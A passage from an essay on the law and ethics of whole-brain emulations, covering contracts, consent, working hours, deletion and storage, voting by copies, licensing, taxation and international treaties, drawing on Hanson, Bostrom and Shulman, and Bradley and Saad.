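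The argument that the copy signed the agreement, because she remembers reading the terms and picking up the pen, also implies that she bought the surgeon's house and married her husband. A thousand copies can't each have the house. A court that gave the copies all of the original's duties and none of her property would be choosing whichever theory of identity favored the hospital.

A simpler rule would treat each copy as a new party who has to agree for herself before she starts work. But Hanson's lenders rely on the copy to repay a debt that her original accepted, and few would pay for a copy who could wake up and reject the loan. The law might allow the original to commit her copies to paying a fair share of their own hardware costs and nothing else. That would keep some lending possible while preventing people from selling their copies into service.

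American courts generally won't order a person to perform personal services, even under a binding contract, and award damages instead. An emulation with the same protection could quit her job but would owe money. Under Hanson's eviction rule, a copy who can't pay loses her hardware, which would make that freedom nearly worthless. Any right to leave a job therefore has to include some time to look for another one while still running.

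### What a copy is owed at work

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They also think consent is often not enough. Someone unusually compliant could agree to poor conditions and then fill a profession with copies, as Hanson's lawyer did. The copies would form what Bostrom and Shulman call an exploited underclass, even though every one of them had consented.

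An employer can also manufacture consent by starting a thousand copies from the same saved state, giving each a different pitch for the job, and keeping the one that agrees. That copy has formally consented. A law could count a refusal by any copy as a refusal by that saved state, and require employers to record every offer so that inspectors would also see the 999 refusals.

Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, set in 2080, shows how severe the problem could become. Governments have restricted advanced AI, and a company called OpenMind has turned to emulation. The company tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When it dislikes the result, it erases her memory and alters her mind. For clerical work, it restores her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. Finally, it rents her out, with special editions for armies and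 totalitarian governments.

Bradley and Saad find ten possible wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, confines and spies on her, and it stunts her abilities. It also exploits her labour and gives her no political voice. Many of these practices are also safety measures. If the company tells Emma when it is testing her, it learns little from the test. If it lets her change her own values freely, it can't promise that she will stay safe.

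OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on the whole, or add enough pleasure to make it so. Bradley and Saad answer that a generous gift doesn't cancel a theft, and that pleasure for a later copy can't compensate an earlier one that the company deleted. Asking Emma's permission doesn't solve the problem either, because the company has to shape her mind before she can answer, and an informed answer would require telling her about the deceptions.

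They also think uncertainty about whether an emulation is conscious does little to excuse the company. They consider it unreasonable to assign less than a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's. In one stage of testing, she and her other versions live through about ten million years in just under two calendar years. Even at 1 per cent, the expected mistreatment is 100,000 years.

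That stage would need about five million emulations at human speed, and all the world's AI chips could now run a few thousand at most. But the first project could wrong even a single emulation in its first month, by deceiving her or by erasing her memory because she objected.

Ordinary labour law would protect an emulation less than it seems to, even if she counted as an employee. American employers must generally pay overtime after 40 hours in a week. An emulation running at five times human speed experiences 40 hours in an eight-hour day, so she could experience 200 hours of work before overtime began. A rule written for emulations would have to count the hours the worker experiences.

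An emulation could spend two real weeks at a virtual beach, and a million copies of it could start work the next morning remembering the holiday. The employer would have paid for only one holiday. This seems acceptable for a copy that works a single day, but if the employer restarted the copies from the same saved state every day for a year, it would get a million years of work for that one holiday. Since each copy would start its day feeling rested, any harm would come from the number of short lives.

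### Deletion, storage and the right to run

Sandberg began to think about deletion after shutting down his office computer one evening and realising that this also erased a simulated neural network. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he decided that the network was simpler than the chemical networks of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. An emulated person's network would be well above that level of complexity.

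Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing advanced AI systems instead of erasing them, so that people can later revive or compensate them. They suggest spending roughly 0.1 per cent of a system's running costs on this, which is 175,000 dollars a year for an emulation that costs 175 million dollars a year to run. A saved state fills 3 to 5 petabytes, and cloud companies charge about a dollar a month to store a terabyte of rarely used data, so that budget would cover storing three to five states for a year. At present prices, an owner could hardly claim that saving an emulation was too expensive.

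Storage becomes harder to afford when an employer runs thousands of one-hour copies, though the employer could save space by recording only how each copy differs from the original. Bradley and Saad also doubt that backups solve the moral problem, because someone has to decide when to make them and nobody can guarantee that a later owner won't erase them.

A stored person may also never run again. An owner could comply with a ban on deletion and still keep her paused for a century. Gizmodo's report raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that she can take part in ordinary society. At present prices, no government could promise that to every emulation.

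The right would be more practical as a condition on creating her. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who can reproduce very rapidly might have to post a bond large enough to cover their offspring's needs. If an emulation costs 10,000 dollars a year to run and the bond earns 4 per cent after inflation, 250,000 dollars would keep her running indefinitely. At 175 million dollars a year, the bond would have to be about 4.4 billion dollars. That would rule out nearly all copying until hardware became much cheaper, which is probably right if the alternative is creating people whom nobody can afford to keep alive.

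A bond would also protect public welfare. A country of 10 million people with $200 billion a year to distribute can give everyone a basic income of $20,000. If companies add 90 million emulations with equal claims, the payment falls to $2,000, which could support an emulation who costs $1,500 a year to run but not a human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society with such minds must either treat them unequally or limit how fast they reproduce.

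They go further and argue that digital minds might eventually have a stronger claim to resources than humans, because they could turn the same resources into much more wellbeing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this fails to distinguish one being with enormous needs from a huge crowd with ordinary needs. The distinction helps with emulations, because their claims become overwhelming mainly through numbers, so limiting their numbers would deal with the problem. At today's prices, the comparison also favors humans, since one emulation costs as much as paying that basic income to 8,750 of them.

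### How to count a million voters

In a hypothetical city with a million voters, 550,000 support candidate A and 450,000 support candidate B. One of B's supporters is an emulation with a full vote. If she makes 100,001 copies of herself before the polls open, and each copy may vote, B wins by one vote.

At 10,000 dollars a year, running a copy for an hour costs 1.14 dollars. If the copies need to exist for only an hour, she can buy the election for about 114,000 dollars. This isn't a threat to any city yet, because at the 2026 price of at least 20,000 dollars an hour per copy, it would cost at least 2 billion dollars and need 25 times as many chips as the world has. But the rule has to be in place before the price falls, because afterwards the copies could vote against adopting it.

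| Voting rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every running emulation has a vote | 550,000 | 550,001 | The election goes to whoever buys more copies |
| The same, after 30 days' residence | 550,000 | 550,001 | Raises the price to about 82 million dollars |
| Copies share their creator's vote | 550,000 | 450,000 | Each copy has a hundred-thousandth of a vote |
| Emulations have no vote | 550,000 | 449,999 | An emulated citizen loses her say |

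Shulman and Bostrom suggest the third rule as one possibility. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, a society would stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They don't consider the rule unfair discrimination, because it would also apply to humans who could duplicate themselves.

Vote-sharing works well for copies made just before an election, but badly once they have lived separately for twenty years. By then one copy might be a judge and another a nurse, with different friends and opposite politics, yet each would still have a hundred-thousandth of a vote. A legislature could gradually give long-lived copies full votes, perhaps limiting how many any family could gain in a decade. A patient family would still gain power that way, but its opponents would have years to respond.

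A law that divided a woman's vote among all her copies could also be abused. A political enemy could steal her file, run a million copies and leave her with almost no vote. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, which here would mean that the thief's copies could not dilute the original's vote. The copies would still be people whom the state had to protect, but they would have less political power than someone otherwise just like them, which is hard on them but difficult to avoid.

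Philosophers also disagree about whether identical copies count separately. Kent (2019) asks in *Replication Ethics* whether running the same life many times is many times as valuable as running it once. In Kent's example, the copies run on sealed computers with identical inputs, so they all have the same thoughts to the end. Copies who live in a city would soon meet different people and start to think differently, so the puzzle hardly applies to copies who vote. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, and on that view deleting even an exact duplicate would matter.

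*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises all the propositions as too conservative and too human. It compares them to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts no longer apply. This criticism may be true for minds that merge, split and rewrite themselves every hour. But the first emulations would be much closer to ordinary people, with names, memories and a single stream of thought, so human rights are a reasonable starting point for them.

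Votes matter partly because a majority can change who owns what. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds eventually receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. If the economy became 100,000 times larger, the human share would still be ten times everything the world has now. The difficulty is making the digital majority keep the bargain after humans have lost the power to enforce it.

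Their suggested answer is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to keep it. They recognise that designing someone's preferences to secure her agreement may be wrong, but reply that a programmer has to give a new mind *some* preferences, and there may be no obvious default. An emulation does have a default, the preferences of the person scanned, so altering an emulation to respect human property would be much closer to altering an existing adult. It would be better to emulate people who already accept the bargain, though choosing voters for their opinions is not very democratic either.

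### Licences, registers and computers

Voting shares and bonds work only if the government knows how many copies exist. A licensing law could require anyone starting an emulation to get permission first, and to show evidence of consent and enough money to run the emulated person. Bostrom and Shulman also want an equivalent of child protection services, because an owner could imprison or torture someone inside a computer without any neighbour hearing it. Carboncopies asks in its ethics framework who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, and a licence would at least identify a responsible person.

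Copies are harder to register than cars because an emulation's file changes every time she learns something, so a digital fingerprint taken on Monday won't match her on Tuesday. The register would need fingerprints of saved states and a log of when each one started, stopped and branched into copies. An honest data centre could easily produce these records, but a dishonest one would leave out the secret copies. Hanson told Hughes that a man's own copies may not report him either.

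Inspectors could check the computers instead. For now, emulations could run only in large data centres, so governments could list those sites and require their operators to know what each customer is running. Inspectors would still have to distinguish an emulation from ordinary AI. The emulation's very large memory and the constant traffic between its neurons would probably help, but the operator could try to disguise both.

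Current computing thresholds would not cover an emulated person. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An emulation would perform that many operations in roughly 4 to 13 months, but they would not count as training, and the emulation may never have been trained. A law meant to cover emulations would have to base its threshold on the machine's capacity or the computation used to run them.

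If emulations later ran on a few dozen chips, inspectors would have to search offices and basements. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society may have to monitor privately owned computers that can house a digital mind. They suggest adapting Shulman's forgetful treaty inspectors to report only crimes. This would preserve some privacy, but the government that sent the inspectors could still decide what counts as a crime.

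The licensing office could become the most dangerous office in the country, because it would know where every emulation was and could order any of them to stop. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a central monopoly. Competition would give a mistreated emulation somewhere else to go, if her owner let her leave, but it would also let owners look for the most lenient regulator. A reasonable mixture would allow several organisations to host and represent emulations, but require a court independent of them all to approve any order to pause, copy or erase one.

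Taxes would be less intrusive than licences. Hanson proposed taxing copies to help the people they displaced. Bradley and Saad suggest a tax aimed at mistreatment. It would multiply two scores, one for how strongly a system appears to have morally important interests and one for how badly its owner would be treating it if it had them. On a scale from 0 to 1, an emulation might score 0.9 for apparent interests and a simple program 0.1. If the treatment of both scored 0.5, the emulation's owner would pay nine times as much.

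That might persuade a company to give its workers more rest. It would do little to stop a dictator or a sadistic billionaire, who could afford to pay, so the worst treatment should be a crime. Bradley and Saad also propose legal protections and bans on particular kinds of system. Bans would be easier to enforce while few groups have the tools. Eckersley and Sandberg prefer open research, which would make bans harder to enforce later, since anyone with enough chips could run the published software.

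### What states could agree on

Human cloning is the nearest precedent for a treaty on emulation. A Council of Europe protocol of 1998 bans creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Emulations have no genes, so the protocol almost certainly doesn't apply to them. In 2005 the United Nations tried to reach a worldwide agreement, but governments were divided over whether to ban cloning for medical research too. They settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Emulation would probably divide them the same way, because some would want to ban all copying of people and others would want to protect research.

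Shulman raises the usual objection to a national ban, that less scrupulous countries would overtake any country that adopted one. Bostrom and Shulman advise the most ethically concerned companies and countries not to take on burdens so heavy that they lose their lead, and prefer rules that many adopt together. In 2023 they also thought it was too early to call for government regulation of digital minds. OpenMind offers a similar excuse, that a worse company would otherwise win the race, and Bradley and Saad point out that companies create the race if they all reason this way.

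The objection is now much weaker for emulation. If AI does the same work for a tiny fraction of the price, a country that forbids copying people gives up almost no output. The ban would sacrifice substantial output only if emulations became cheap or proved to have some ability that AI lacked. Governments that want a treaty therefore have a good reason to negotiate before either happens.

Bradley and Saad would like a worldwide halt to emulations and AI systems more advanced than today's best until people know how to make them safe and treat them well, though they admit this may be unrealistic. States that depend on AI would give up much less under an agreement limited to emulation. They might accept a ban on running anyone without that person's consent, a duty to protect stolen copies instead of erasing or using them, and joint inspection of the few data centres large enough to matter. A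 state that refused to join could still offer itself as a haven, but it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips. Only a few countries can make these chips, and the makers could refuse to sell them.

The hardest person to bind would be a ruler who wanted an emulation of himself to govern after his death. Most constitutions would make his office vacant when he died and have no provision for a copy to inherit it. He could rewrite his own country's constitution, but other governments could still announce in advance that they would not recognise an emulation as head of state, sign treaties with it or let it draw on the country's foreign reserves. This would require little of those governments and would give his generals and ministers a reason to prefer a living successor, though it would not remove him from power.
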